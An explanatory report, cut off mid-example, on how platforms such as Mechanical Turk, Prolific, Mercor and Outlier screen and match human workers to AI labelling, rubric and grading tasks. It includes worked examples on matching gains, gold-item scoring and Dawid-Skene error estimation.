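# Does matching workers' skills to tasks improve the data used to train and evaluate AI?

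## What is being matched, and where does human judgement enter AI?

Companies that build AI systems pay large numbers of people for their judgement. These people label photographs, write sample answers for a chatbot to imitate, say which of two answers is better, and grade an AI system's work. Many of them find the work through online platforms. Each platform needs a way to assign jobs, and one way is to match people's skills to the work.

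A *worker* is anyone, from a student to a physician, who earns money through a platform by labelling, writing, comparing or grading material for AI. The *requester* is the company or researcher who posts the work and pays for the answers. A *task* is a kind of work, such as checking medical answers, and an *item* is one question within it.

Amazon Mechanical Turk offers short jobs to an open crowd, while Mercor places professionals with AI companies. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company's network has more than five million experts. Three months earlier, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a day. On those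 figures, fewer than one in a hundred of the network's experts are paid on a given day, so a person or a program has to choose among them.

### Where the judgements go

The oldest use of human judgement in AI is labelling. A worker draws a box around each person in a photograph or names the species of a plant, and a model learns to do the same. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes labelling from evaluation, where the worker judges something that already exists, and from production, where the worker makes something new.

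Chatbots need the other two kinds as well. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and at that stage it mostly reproduces the text's patterns, including bad ones. So developers pay people to write good answers for the model to learn from. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's workers wrote these answers following instructions from the researchers, who answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Such answers can be expensive. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering specialist questions, including one about testing genetic variants on a budget of under $50,000, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost roughly $200, and OpenAI used the answers to train its models.

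Workers can compare outputs more quickly than they can write them. A worker reads two or more outputs and picks the best one, and the recorded choices are called *preference data*. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes how this data is usually used in training. A *reward model* learns from the workers' choices to score any output, including those no worker has seen. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference data. Workers' mistakes also enter the chatbot through training, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that errors people make under time pressure end up trained into the system.

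A preference records which answer was chosen but not why, so rubrics are increasingly used. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging answers to one particular prompt. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call the finest-grained rubrics atomic. Each criterion in an atomic rubric is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer mentions a drug interaction. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade an AI system's financial memos and legal briefs. A program can also apply rubrics. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), researchers took 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, had one of Google's Gemini models check a small language model's answers against them, and used the resulting score as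 the reward. The average score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then slipped back. The researchers had set aside a fifth of the prompts for validation, so only about 2,400 yes-or-no criteria steered the whole run, and a badly chosen criterion would have affected the training every time the program applied it.

Human judgement also enters AI through the answer keys of benchmarks, the fixed sets of items on which developers score their models. If the key is wrong, a model loses marks for answering correctly. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work that found such errors in widely used benchmarks, enough to make measures of model performance less reliable.

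AI systems now do some of this judging themselves. In constitutional AI, a model compares outputs against principles that people have chosen. *Rubricon* (2026) goes further by generating the rubrics automatically. Its researchers used them to train a model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions. But to test the model, they graded it on 500 other prompts against rubrics that experts had written. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements remain critical at every stage, from curating data to auditing the finished system. People may be making fewer individual judgements, but each principle, rubric or answer key they provide governs far more training or testing than a single label did.

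### Screening, matching and redundancy

A requester who wants better answers can change who gives them or how many to collect.

*Screening* admits only some workers to a project. *Matching* then determines which admitted worker gets which task or item. *Redundancy* means collecting several workers' answers to the same item and combining them, most simply by majority vote. If three workers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, at three times the price. Voting fails when only a few workers know the answer and the rest outvote them.

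Matching needs information about both the worker and the work. A *skill profile* is a platform's recorded estimate of what a worker can do, and it may draw on the worker's own claims, credentials, tests or past work. A *complexity score* is a rating that a person or program gives a task or item before the work begins, to show how demanding it is. It differs from *difficulty*, which is how often workers of a given ability get the item wrong. For example, a forty-page contract may get a high complexity score even if the question about it is easy.

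Either measure can be unreliable or invalid. It is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it predicts what it is supposed to predict. A test that places a worker at the same level every time is reliable, but it is useless if that level is unrelated to how well they do the work. One common check is to mix in *gold items*, whose answers the requester already knows.

The word "matching" also covers two different practices. In one, a person makes the match. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes freelance sites such as Upwork, where the requester reads interested candidates' profiles and picks one, and open marketplaces, where workers choose from the tasks they are eligible for. Recruiters' decisions also belong in this category. At Mercor, according to Fortune, an AI system interviews applicants and staff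 review the interviews, so people take part in the decision.

In the other practice, a program computes the match, usually from past answers. The iCrowd system, for instance, estimates each worker's accuracy from gold items and from answers to similar items, then reserves each new item for the workers with the best estimates. Other programs use listed skills. One method in the survey arranges skills as a tree, measures how far a worker's skills are from those the task requires, and assigns the most specialised tasks first, to the workers with the fewest skills. This presumably keeps versatile workers free for the remaining tasks.

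Evidence about matching by algorithm does not transfer to matching by recruiters, or vice versa. A trial in which an algorithm beats random assignment does not show that a recruiter reading CVs would also beat random assignment. A platform that advertises "matching" may use either method or both.

### Four assignment problems

Hettiachchi and colleagues divide the computed kind into four problems.

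1. **Which task?** Given several tasks and several workers, send each worker to the task where that worker is likely to produce the best work.
2. **Which item?** Within a single task of, say, 1,000 tweets, choose the particular tweets that each worker should label. Finding the best possible assignment is NP-hard, which in practice means that working systems settle for approximations.
3. **How many answers per item?** Requesters usually fix one number in advance for every item. Easy items then get more answers than they need and hard ones too few. Adaptive methods keep asking until the answer looks settled. Another method plans the numbers under a given budget, on the assumption that each extra answer helps less than the one before.
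4. **How to spend the budget?** A requester with a fixed sum might try to complete as many tasks as possible, or to get the highest accuracy the money will buy.

The four problems overlap, since money spent on a fifth opinion about one tweet can't be spent on a first opinion about another. Every platform solves all four, if only by default. When Hettiachchi and colleagues surveyed the field, typical platforms assigned the items within a task at random or in rotation.

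### Ana and Ben, Cara and Dev

Suppose two workers each do half the items in a project. Half the items are medical, and the other half ask whether a tweet is sarcastic. Ana is right 90% of the time on medical items and 60% on sarcasm. Ben's accuracy is the reverse. A second project has the same items but employs Cara, who is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and Dev, who is right 60% of the time on both.

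| | Ana and Ben | Cara and Dev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | 75% | 75% |
| Matching, each worker doing half | 90% | 75% |
| Screening on average skill | 75% | 90% |

Under random assignment, each item is equally likely to go to either worker, so the expected accuracy in both projects is 75%, the average of 90% and 60%. Matching gives Ana the medical items and Ben the sarcasm items, so every item goes to someone who is right 90% of the time. Screening on average skill doesn't improve accuracy here because both workers average 75%, so any cutoff admits both or excludes both. Dropping one of them at random would leave the other to do everything at 75%.

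The opposite is true of Cara and Dev. Dev is right on 60% of whichever half of the work he gets, so no equal split raises accuracy above 75%. Excluding him raises it to 90%, but Cara must then do twice as much or the project must take longer.

Matching workers to tasks helps only when one worker's lead over another changes from task to task. Ana leads Ben by 30 percentage points on medical items and trails him by 30 on sarcasm, a swing of 60 points. For two workers sharing two equal tasks, the gain from matching over random assignment is a quarter of that swing, here 15 points. Although Cara is better than Dev at both tasks, she leads by the same 30 points on each, so the swing and the gain are both zero.

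The table also assumes that somebody knows these percentages. Matching on inaccurate profiles can be worse than not matching at all. If the platform's profiles swapped Ana and Ben, it would send her the sarcasm tasks and him the medical ones, and accuracy would drop to 60%, well below that of random assignment, which needs no profiles.

### Right answers and opinions

This arithmetic assumes that answers can be right or wrong. Whether a stated drug dose is correct doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Whether a tweet is sarcastic is less clear, but the person who wrote it knows what they meant, so an answer key is possible in principle. If the question is whether the tweet is offensive, saying that Ana is "right" 60% of the time would mean only that she agrees that often with whoever wrote the key.

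Coyne ties the choice of workers to the kind of question they face. For the drug dose, the requester should want expertise, and agreement between workers is a reasonable sign that they are converging on the truth. For whether a chatbot should repeat offensive words from a popular song, Coyne's standard is what the community thinks. The requester then needs a representative group and should record how opinion divides, including, for example, that 30% of people object, instead of keeping only the majority view. On a politically controversial question, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, Coyne would give a representative group real authority over the outcome, much as a legislature has. On matters of style, the company may want workers who share its own taste. OpenAI's researchers did something similar for InstructGPT, though not only for style, by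 counting it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

So a "high-quality" answer may be one that is true, one that reflects what a population thinks, or one that the requester would have given. The usual checks don't distinguish between these. Harvey and colleagues note that workers can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way, and that disagreement may come from carelessness, vague instructions, an item with too little information, or a real difference of values. Retraining or removing workers can fix carelessness but not vague instructions, and where workers' values differ, it discards the differences the requester set out to collect.

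Many tasks mix the two kinds of question. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, and some of them grade verse. A poet can surely spot a broken metre more reliably than most people, but whether the poem is any good is partly a matter of taste. Similarly, a worker might have to choose between two replies to a frightened patient, one more accurate and the other kinder. A physician can judge the accuracy better than most people, but has no obvious advantage in deciding how much kindness should count. The physician's medical knowledge and personal values both affect the choice, and preference data records only the choice. Coyne would split such judgements into separate questions and choose different workers for each. If the requester asks physicians only which reply is better overall, the reward model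 learns their values along with their medical knowledge. This is a form of selection bias if the people the model is meant to serve would weigh accuracy and kindness differently.

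## How do platforms decide who gets which task?

Platforms differ in who makes the decisions between a worker signing up and answering a first paid item. On an open marketplace, the worker makes most of them, within limits that the requester sets. On a profiled panel, the platform keeps a skill profile of each worker, and the requester picks a group. Expert networks make most of the decisions themselves, using both software and recruiters.

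### Open marketplaces

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known open marketplace until Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Amazon gave no specific reason, but AI systems had been taking over some of the simple work on the site (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). The site's procedure for assigning tasks still matters because researchers ran so many experiments on crowd work there.

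On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters screened workers, and workers then chose their own tasks. New workers could browse tasks once Amazon had approved their accounts. In the platform's *FAQs*, Amazon promised them a choice of thousands. The requester set the price, the number of workers per item and the conditions for taking part, such as a country, a minimum number of past jobs or a pass on the requester's own test. A very common condition was a minimum approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters had accepted. Requesters could also pay extra to restrict a task to Master Workers, whom Amazon had picked on past performance. An item went to whichever eligible workers accepted it first, and nobody compared them to see who would do it better.

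The approval rate was a crude filter. If a requester neither accepted nor rejected work within 30 days, Amazon approved it automatically, so a worker could reach a rate of 99% partly on work that nobody had checked. The rate also combined all kinds of tasks. It might have helped a requester tell Cara, who is good at everything, from Dev, who isn't. But Ana and Ben, the specialists in medicine and sarcasm, would have looked the same if each had done a mix of both kinds of task.

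Software can compare eligible workers before assigning a task. WorkFusion's patent *Best worker available for worker assessment* describes one way to do this. Workers first do a benchmark task, and the software records the best performers. Each new task goes to one of them if any is free, and otherwise to a random worker. The software can also infer from a worker's history that they excel in one area, and advertise tasks with matching keywords to them. The patent's sample task pays two cents, and at that price it may well be cheaper to risk a random worker than to wait for a good one. The patent does not prove that WorkFusion's customers ever used the method.

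### Profiled panels

Prolific, which began by finding participants for academic surveys, tests some of its workers on skills that AI companies want. Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* describes three tests:

- **Fact-checking.** The worker finds the factual errors in a text, marks the passages and supplies references that show they are wrong.
- **Comparative reasoning.** The worker reads several AI answers, picks the best one against a set of criteria and justifies the choice.
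- **Structured writing.** The worker writes step-by-step instructions for something like preparing a drink. Prolific scores them on clarity, sequence, completeness and accessibility.

Prolific has no test for labelling images and video. It counts workers as qualified if they have done such tasks on the site before, which it takes as a sign of both familiarity and proficiency. Past work does seem to show familiarity, but a person can do a job many times without doing it well.

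The requester either selects one of these groups or writes a sentence describing the workers they want, such as fact-checkers who live in the US. Prolific then shows how many people fit and recommends a pay rate, which is higher for these workers because of their qualifications. Any worker in the group can join the study until it is full.

The requester therefore has to work out which skill the task needs, and Prolific gives little guidance on this. It recommends both its fact-checkers and its comparative reasoners for training chatbots on preference data, and all six of its specialist groups for creating training data. A requester who wants people to compare two medical answers could reasonably choose either the fact-checkers or the comparative reasoners, and that choice would change who does the task.

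Prolific claims that using these workers can improve the quality and reliability of a dataset. But it gives no pass marks and doesn't compare their work with that of its other participants, so we can't tell from this source whether such tests predict good work.

### From labelling to rubrics

Drawing boxes around people in photographs takes care but no professional training, and a marketplace or panel can supply plenty of workers for it. Since about 2025, AI companies have also been spending heavily on lawyers, bankers and doctors. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge that looked into the reasons.

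According to Dzieza, chatbots that had learned from ordinary graders were very good at sounding smart but still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run a model's code and check whether it works, which lets the model improve by trial and error. No one can test a legal brief or an advertising slogan this way, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics describing what a good one looks like. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing these rubrics to designing the bar exam.

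The work has split into several jobs. Some people write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. Others write the ideal answer, or set out every step they took to reach it. Workers may also have to write "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. A lawyer who writes excellent rubrics may be poor at writing stumpers, and a profile that lists only a law degree won't show this.

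Advisor Perspectives reports that the best-paid workers earn up to $1,000 an hour. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit professionals, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more.

Average earnings are much lower. The Star reported that Mercor's 30,000 contractors shared a little over $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $100 an hour, that is an hour and twenty minutes of work, so the average contractor must earn far less than the headline rates or work very short days. Scale AI is larger than Mercor by headcount. It claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to Dzieza, though that count may include many people without work.

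### How Mercor and Outlier choose

An expert network may seek out a worker who has never heard of it. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science writer John Horgan quotes an email from "Aditya", who cited Horgan's journalism and books and suggested Mercor's network of generalists. Horgan wasn't sure whether Aditya was a person. A recruiter at Outlier, Scale AI's platform, contacted Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, through her university's job portal. Nieman Lab reports that the recruiter thought she suited a "writing expert" role, though she had no experience of data work or machine learning.

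Workers who find Mercor on their own start with its list of openings. They can sort it by "job fit", which puts the roles that match their profile at the top. To apply, a worker uploads a CV, confirms the right to work and completes any assessments the role requires. Software reads the CV, and Mercor warns applicants to avoid tables, images and complex designs because the software may misread them, which could leave the worker's profile incomplete.

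The worker then has an interview with an AI system, which usually takes about 20 minutes, according to Mercor's *AI Interview*. The system asks questions specific to the role, transcribes the answers and evaluates them. If another role requires the same interview, the result carries over. A worker may retake an interview up to three times, and only the latest attempt counts, although hiring managers can see the number of retakes.

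Mercor calls this interview its "standard and only" way of screening candidates, and claims that it makes evaluation consistent and fair. But "standard and only" doesn't fit Mercor's own job advertisements. *Expert Interviewer* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people who will interview engineers already on a shortlist. Each interviewer spends about 20 minutes with a candidate, follows a rubric and sorts the candidate into "advance", "hold" or "pass". Mercor also screens people who apply through LinkedIn on their profile and CV. So at least some candidates face three screens: a CV check, an AI interview and a human interview. A hiring team makes the final decision, and rejected candidates get no specific feedback.

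Hiring teams on Mercor can offer workers jobs they never applied for and may not have seen. Mercor's *Instant Work Offers* explains that software can mark a worker as prequalified based on match scores, availability, interviews and skills. A member of the hiring team can also find workers through a search, such as Mercor's example, "Patent lawyers in Brazil". This is the closest Mercor comes to matching by algorithm, but the software only suggests workers, and the hiring team decides whether to send an offer.

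Outlier leaves more of the selection to software. The engineer who built its sign-up system, identified only as Corey, described the process in an interview with Outlier (2025). The software extracts skills from a worker's CV and compares them with the worker's LinkedIn profile. It checks technical skills through GitHub, where programmers publish code, or through Google Scholar or an academic email address. The worker chooses skills to claim, ideally no more than ten, and takes short video assessments to confirm them. After an identity check, the software shows the worker a selection of projects.

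The worker can then accept or decline a project. According to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*, each project also has its own qualification stage, in which the worker reads the guidelines and completes assessment tasks before paid work begins. This last test is probably the most relevant, since it uses the project's own instructions.

Corey claims that workers see only projects that match their verified skills, and that this leads to higher success rates and better earnings. Outlier is more modest in its FAQ, saying that projects "may not always match your specific field". The company gives no success rates. Corey also says that early success brings a higher ranking, which then leads to better projects. If so, a capable worker whose first project happens to be unsuitable could start with a low ranking and have few chances to improve it.

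Other networks use similar criteria. At OneForma, recruiters match people to projects using their CVs, listed skills and stated interests. Alignerr considers skills, current demand and the worker's availability, and tells new workers that an empty list of projects is normal.

### After the offer

Mercor's careful selection of workers may end once it offers them a place on a project. Dzieza followed one worker, called Katya in the feature, who had left journalism for content marketing and then lost work to AI. Mercor's AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her CV, and a job offer arrived a few weeks later. She signed a contract and was soon in a chat channel with hundreds of other people, writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

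Her next offer was to grade chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people practising their English. The email arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before an introductory call. Managers announced that new tasks were coming, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out, so nobody decided which worker should get which item. Mechanical Turk has the same first-come rule, but this project had a far more elaborate process for selecting workers. A screenwriter working for Mercor described a similar scramble to Dzieza. On projects like these, the skill profile affects who gets in, but each item goes to whichever of those people is available to claim it first.

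Skills can also count for little when platforms reassign workers. Lindsay, a graphic designer and illustrator, did some graphic-design work for Mercor and then accepted a job tagging the contents of Instagram videos for Meta. The job paid $21 an hour, and about 5,000 other people were doing it. Mercor ended the project in November 2025, earlier than it had told workers to expect, and invited thousands of them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

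Dzieza traces much of this upheaval to the way AI companies buy data. A company finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a network to find chemists. After they produce a batch, work stops while the company trains on it and looks at the results. The company may then decide that it wants only organic chemists, and everyone else has to leave. In effect, the requester has changed the screening criteria mid-project, so a chemist who was a good match may no longer be one, even though their skills haven't declined.

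Speed matters as well. One worker told Dzieza that people who admitted to exceeding the target time on a hard task were sometimes gone the next day. At Surge AI, a worker with a master's degree in divinity had been teaching voice models to speak with the right emotion. He logged in one morning to find his task list empty and the support button no longer working. He never learned whether the quality of his work was a factor.

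Dzieza's interviewees are not a random sample, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. But Mercor doesn't dispute the interruptions. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists waiting for work, loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems.

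### Who rates the task?

Platforms describe in some detail how they assess workers but say much less about how they assess tasks. None of these four publishes a complexity score for its tasks.

| Platform | Who judges how demanding a task is | What a worker can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical Turk (closed) | The requester | Pay, description and entry conditions |
| Prolific | The requester, by choosing a skill group | Pay and description |
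| Outlier | Not disclosed | Pay and any degree requirement |
| Mercor | Not disclosed | Pay and the requirements of the role |

Outlier comes closest to publishing a scale of task complexity. It says that pay depends partly on a project's complexity, and that some projects require a bachelor's degree, a master's or a PhD, depending on how complex and specialised they are. Outlier must therefore grade its projects somehow, but it doesn't publish the scale or the method. Mercor's index of documents for workers lists 38 guides, on subjects from peer endorsements to tax, but none is about task complexity.

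Pay is therefore the nearest thing to a complexity score that workers can see, but it reflects complexity poorly. On her third project, Katya had to stump the model as well as write rubrics, in the same amount of time as before, for $8 an hour less. Lindsay's pay fell by 24% for identical work. In both cases, Mercor seems to have based the rate on what it could get people to accept.

WorkFusion's patent describes measuring a question's difficulty by the average time workers take to answer it. The software flags a question as difficult if that time is above the average for all questions. This could help when a requester wants another opinion on a question that several people have already answered. A new question has no response times yet, so the software would have to choose the first worker without them. A slow answer may also mean only that the worker had a long document to read. The software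 could allow for this, since it also records the document's length.

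## How can a platform know what a worker can do?

A skill profile is a prediction of how well a worker will do future tasks. A worker's legal training, for example, matters to a requester only as evidence of how often that worker will be right about the next contract. Platforms base these predictions on workers' descriptions of themselves, credentials, approval rates, tests, gold items, interviews, and how often workers agree with each other. Some of this evidence is much better than the rest, and none of it is useful if someone other than the person who earned the profile does the work.

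### What workers say about themselves

Asking workers what they are good at is easy. *Effects of Expertise Assessment on the Quality of Task Routing* reports a 2013 experiment by ul Hassan, O'Riain and Curry that tested how useful the answers are. Eleven volunteers answered questions about films, and 26 answered questions about film stars. They first rated their own knowledge of each genre or star on a five-point scale, then took a test with questions such as whether Tom Hanks was born in Concord, California. For each new question, software picked the most promising volunteer based on either the ratings or the test.

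Picking workers by test result gave the most accurate answers. Picking them by self-rating worked worse for films than for film stars, probably because the film group had rated themselves on whole genres. Someone can know action films well and still not know a particular fact about one of them. A worker who ticks "law" on a sign-up form is claiming to know a subject at least as broad as a film genre.

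Testing took more effort, though, requiring 100 questions for each member of the film group, compared with 42 ratings. The film group also ended up less interested in film stars than at the start. So the researchers tried a compromise, testing people only on subjects they claimed to know something about. This cut the work by 20% to 50% and kept accuracy within 5% of full testing. It failed on films when the software tested only the subjects that a volunteer had rated "excellent".

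Unlike these volunteers, the contributors whom Gao, Xiong and colleagues studied in *Cognitive Bias and Reassignment* had money at stake. On a Chinese platform, they chose their own tasks, wrote questions for chatbots and earned a reward if a reviewer accepted the result. The study covered 371 contributors and 46,224 submissions from March and April 2024. People with doctorates made up 82% of the participants in a task called "weak correlation reasoning", but reviewers accepted only 43% of their work on it, compared with 51% of their work overall.

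Gao and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who lack a skill to overrate themselves at it. That explanation goes beyond the data, because nobody asked the contributors how good they thought they were, and they may have chosen the task because it interested them. But the result is still evidence against letting workers sort themselves by skill.

Workers can also lie about their skills, which does the most damage when the skill is rare. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 workers are physicians and 1% of the others falsely claim to be. That adds 99 impostors, so a requester who selects "physicians" gets a group that is about half fake. Location is easy to fake too. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 52 requesters. One knew that workers could get past a country filter by using a VPN, which disguises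 where a computer is. Another tried to reach people in Britain, Australia and the US by posting tasks during working hours in those countries.

### Credentials and approval rates

A degree is harder to fake than a self-reported skill, and a platform can check it fairly easily, but it is evidence of ability in only one field. On the platform that Gao and colleagues studied, contributors with only a high-school education had a median acceptance rate of about 70%, compared with 45% for those with a bachelor's degree. The rate for contributors with a medical background was about 30%.

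Gao and colleagues still recommend professionals for professional subjects, and the comparison doesn't show that platforms should avoid doctors. One of the tasks was to invent a situation that calls for an emotional reply from an AI assistant, which has little to do with a medical degree. The groups also chose different tasks, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. A degree can be a good reason to send someone the items in their own field (matching) but a poor reason to prefer them for everything else (screening).

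Approval rates are free to the requester, which may explain their popularity. The requesters whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed used different cutoffs, with one requiring 95%, another 98% and a third 99%. The minimum number of past tasks they required ranged from 50 to 1,000. They also disagreed about Amazon's Master Workers. One requester had calculated that their better work more than repaid the surcharge, while another had stopped using them after reading on a forum that ordinary filters would find the same people.

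The more basic problem is that requesters approve nearly everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared Prolific workers' submissions with their ChatGPT histories. Requesters approved 99.6% of the submissions for which workers had used ChatGPT and 99.7% of the rest, so a 99% approval record on Prolific is slightly below average. Requesters also paid for all 60 of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions where the instructions had visibly forbidden AI.

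### Tests and gold items

In a qualification test, workers do a sample of the work before the paid work begins. Gold items are tasks with known answers, mixed unannounced into a batch of paid work. Both measure accuracy directly, but the test measures it when workers are trying to qualify, while gold items measure it during routine work. Both are expensive because someone has to establish the right answers beforehand, and the requester then pays workers for answers it already has. Workers also share the answers to old items, and test scores then reflect access to those answers rather than skill.

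Even a score earned honestly is imprecise when it is based on few items. If a worker gets 16 of 20 gold items right, the score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. With the same score on 100 items, the interval is 71% to 87%, and on 400 items it is 76% to 84%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items.

A pass mark of 16 out of 20 will let some weak workers through. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 4% chance of failing. A cautious platform would pull a new worker's score towards the average until more results came in. If the average worker scores 70%, for example, it could treat the newcomer as having answered 20 more items at that rate, which would lower a score of 16 out of 20 from 80% to 75%.

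Matching needs more of this evidence than screening does. A platform can screen Cara and Dev with one overall score each, but to match Ana and Ben it needs separate scores for medicine and sarcasm. Outlier suggests that workers claim up to ten skills, so testing each skill with 20 gold items would take 200 items per worker. Even then, the platform could misrank workers of similar ability. If one worker's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 70%, the weaker one will outscore the stronger on a 20-item test nearly one time in five.

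All these figures are accurate only if the gold items are typical of the work. If the gold items are easier than the rest, every score will be too high, and the platform can detect this only by measuring item difficulty.

### Interviews and work samples

Personnel psychologists have studied for decades which hiring methods predict job performance. They measure each method by the correlation between its results and job performance, which is 0 if the method is useless and 1 if it is perfect. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the evidence and found that these correlations were considerably lower than the field had believed.

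The main reason for the revision is that researchers had corrected too much for narrow ranges of test scores. When employers hire the people who do well on a test, those employees' scores fall in a narrow range, which makes the correlation between scores and job performance look weaker than it is. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees whose employers had hired them by other means, so their scores varied more than researchers had assumed. Some psychologists think the revision went too far, especially for tests of general mental ability.

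The correlations in the first column below come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The second column converts each correlation into the chance that a candidate who scores in the top half on the method will also perform in the top half on the job, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Random selection would give 50%.

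| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance of being in the top half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

A structured interview asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers against a fixed standard, while an unstructured one is more like a conversation. Structured interviews predict job performance best of the methods compared, but their results also vary the most between workplaces. In about a tenth of settings, the correlation between interview scores and job performance is 0.18 or lower. Results from work samples vary less, and the corresponding figure is 0.21. Combining methods helps, and the average correlation for combinations of up to five methods was 0.47.

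Interviews may lead partly because these studies measure overall performance in an ordinary job. That includes things like reliability and getting on with colleagues, which a good interviewer can ask about. A platform that only wants to know how often someone will spot an error in a legal brief should probably put more weight on how they do on a sample of briefs.

Mercor's AI interview resembles a structured interview because its questions are specific to the role, but the 0.42 for structured interviews may not apply to it. Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were still waiting for a body of evidence on newer methods, including video interviews without a live interviewer. To find out how well its interview predicts performance, Mercor would have to compare interview scores with later accuracy, ideally after hiring some people who had scored badly.

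Automated interviews are attractive because they cost less. At Mercor's rate of $50 to $60 an hour, a 20-minute interview by a person costs $17 to $20, not counting the time to read the notes, and a program can interview thousands of people at once. Mercor allows retakes, which help nervous applicants but reward practice. Candidates at home may also be able to read out a chatbot's answers.

### Agreement with other workers

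Requesters can avoid the expense of an answer key by using the answers workers have already given. Several requesters in Rothschild and colleagues' study took the most common answer as correct, and some rejected the work of anyone who disagreed. But a majority vote gives a careless worker's answer as much weight as a careful worker's. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and each worker's error rates together, without an answer key.

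Suppose Eve, Finn and Gus each check the same 400 chatbot answers for factual errors. Half of the answers are faulty. Eve flags 90% of the faulty answers, while Finn and Gus are more lenient and each flag only 40%. Each of the three also flags 10% of the sound answers. The requester sees only the flags. Assume the counts match these rates exactly.

1. Guess the answers. The usual starting point is a majority vote, which labels an answer faulty if at least two workers flag it. That gives 124 faulty answers and 276 sound ones, and the vote is right 78% of the time. Its biggest mistake concerns 81 answers that Eve alone flagged. The vote calls them all sound, but about 65 of them are faulty.
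2. Estimate each worker's error table. Treat the guesses as true and count. Eve flagged 119 of the 124 "faulty" answers, or 96%, and 81 of the 276 "sound" ones, or 29%. Finn flagged 64% and 8%, and so did Gus.
3. Re-estimate the answers. Take an answer that only Eve flagged. The odds that it is faulty start at 124 to 276. Eve's flag multiplies them by 96/29, because she flags "faulty" answers that much more often than "sound" ones. Finn and Gus didn't flag it, and each of them multiplies the odds by 36/92. The result is an 18% chance that the answer is faulty, where the vote had in effect said zero.
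4. Repeat. Recount the error tables, with an 18% chance counting as 18% of a faulty answer. Finn and Gus now appear to have missed more errors, so their silence counts for less and the 18% rises to 25%. Keep going until the numbers stop changing.

| | First estimate | Final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty answers that Eve flags | 96% | 90% |
| Sound answers that Eve flags | 29% | 10% |
| Faulty answers that Finn or Gus flags | 64% | 40% |
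| Sound answers that Finn or Gus flags | 8% | 10% |
| Chance that an answer only Eve flagged is faulty | 18% | 80% |

The method has recovered everyone's true error rates, and it now gets 90% of the answers right. Eve alone would also have got 90%, so Finn and Gus added almost nothing except a way to find out that Eve was better. Real data would be messier, and with only a few items per worker, the error tables would be as unreliable as any other estimate from a small sample.

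Dawid and Skene's method relies on workers making their mistakes independently. Suppose the same three people judge whether each of 100 drug doses is within the official guideline. Eighty are straightforward, and everyone gets them right. The other 20 were acceptable until a revision last year lowered the limit. Eve has read the revision and says no to all 20, but Finn and Gus haven't read it and say yes to them all.

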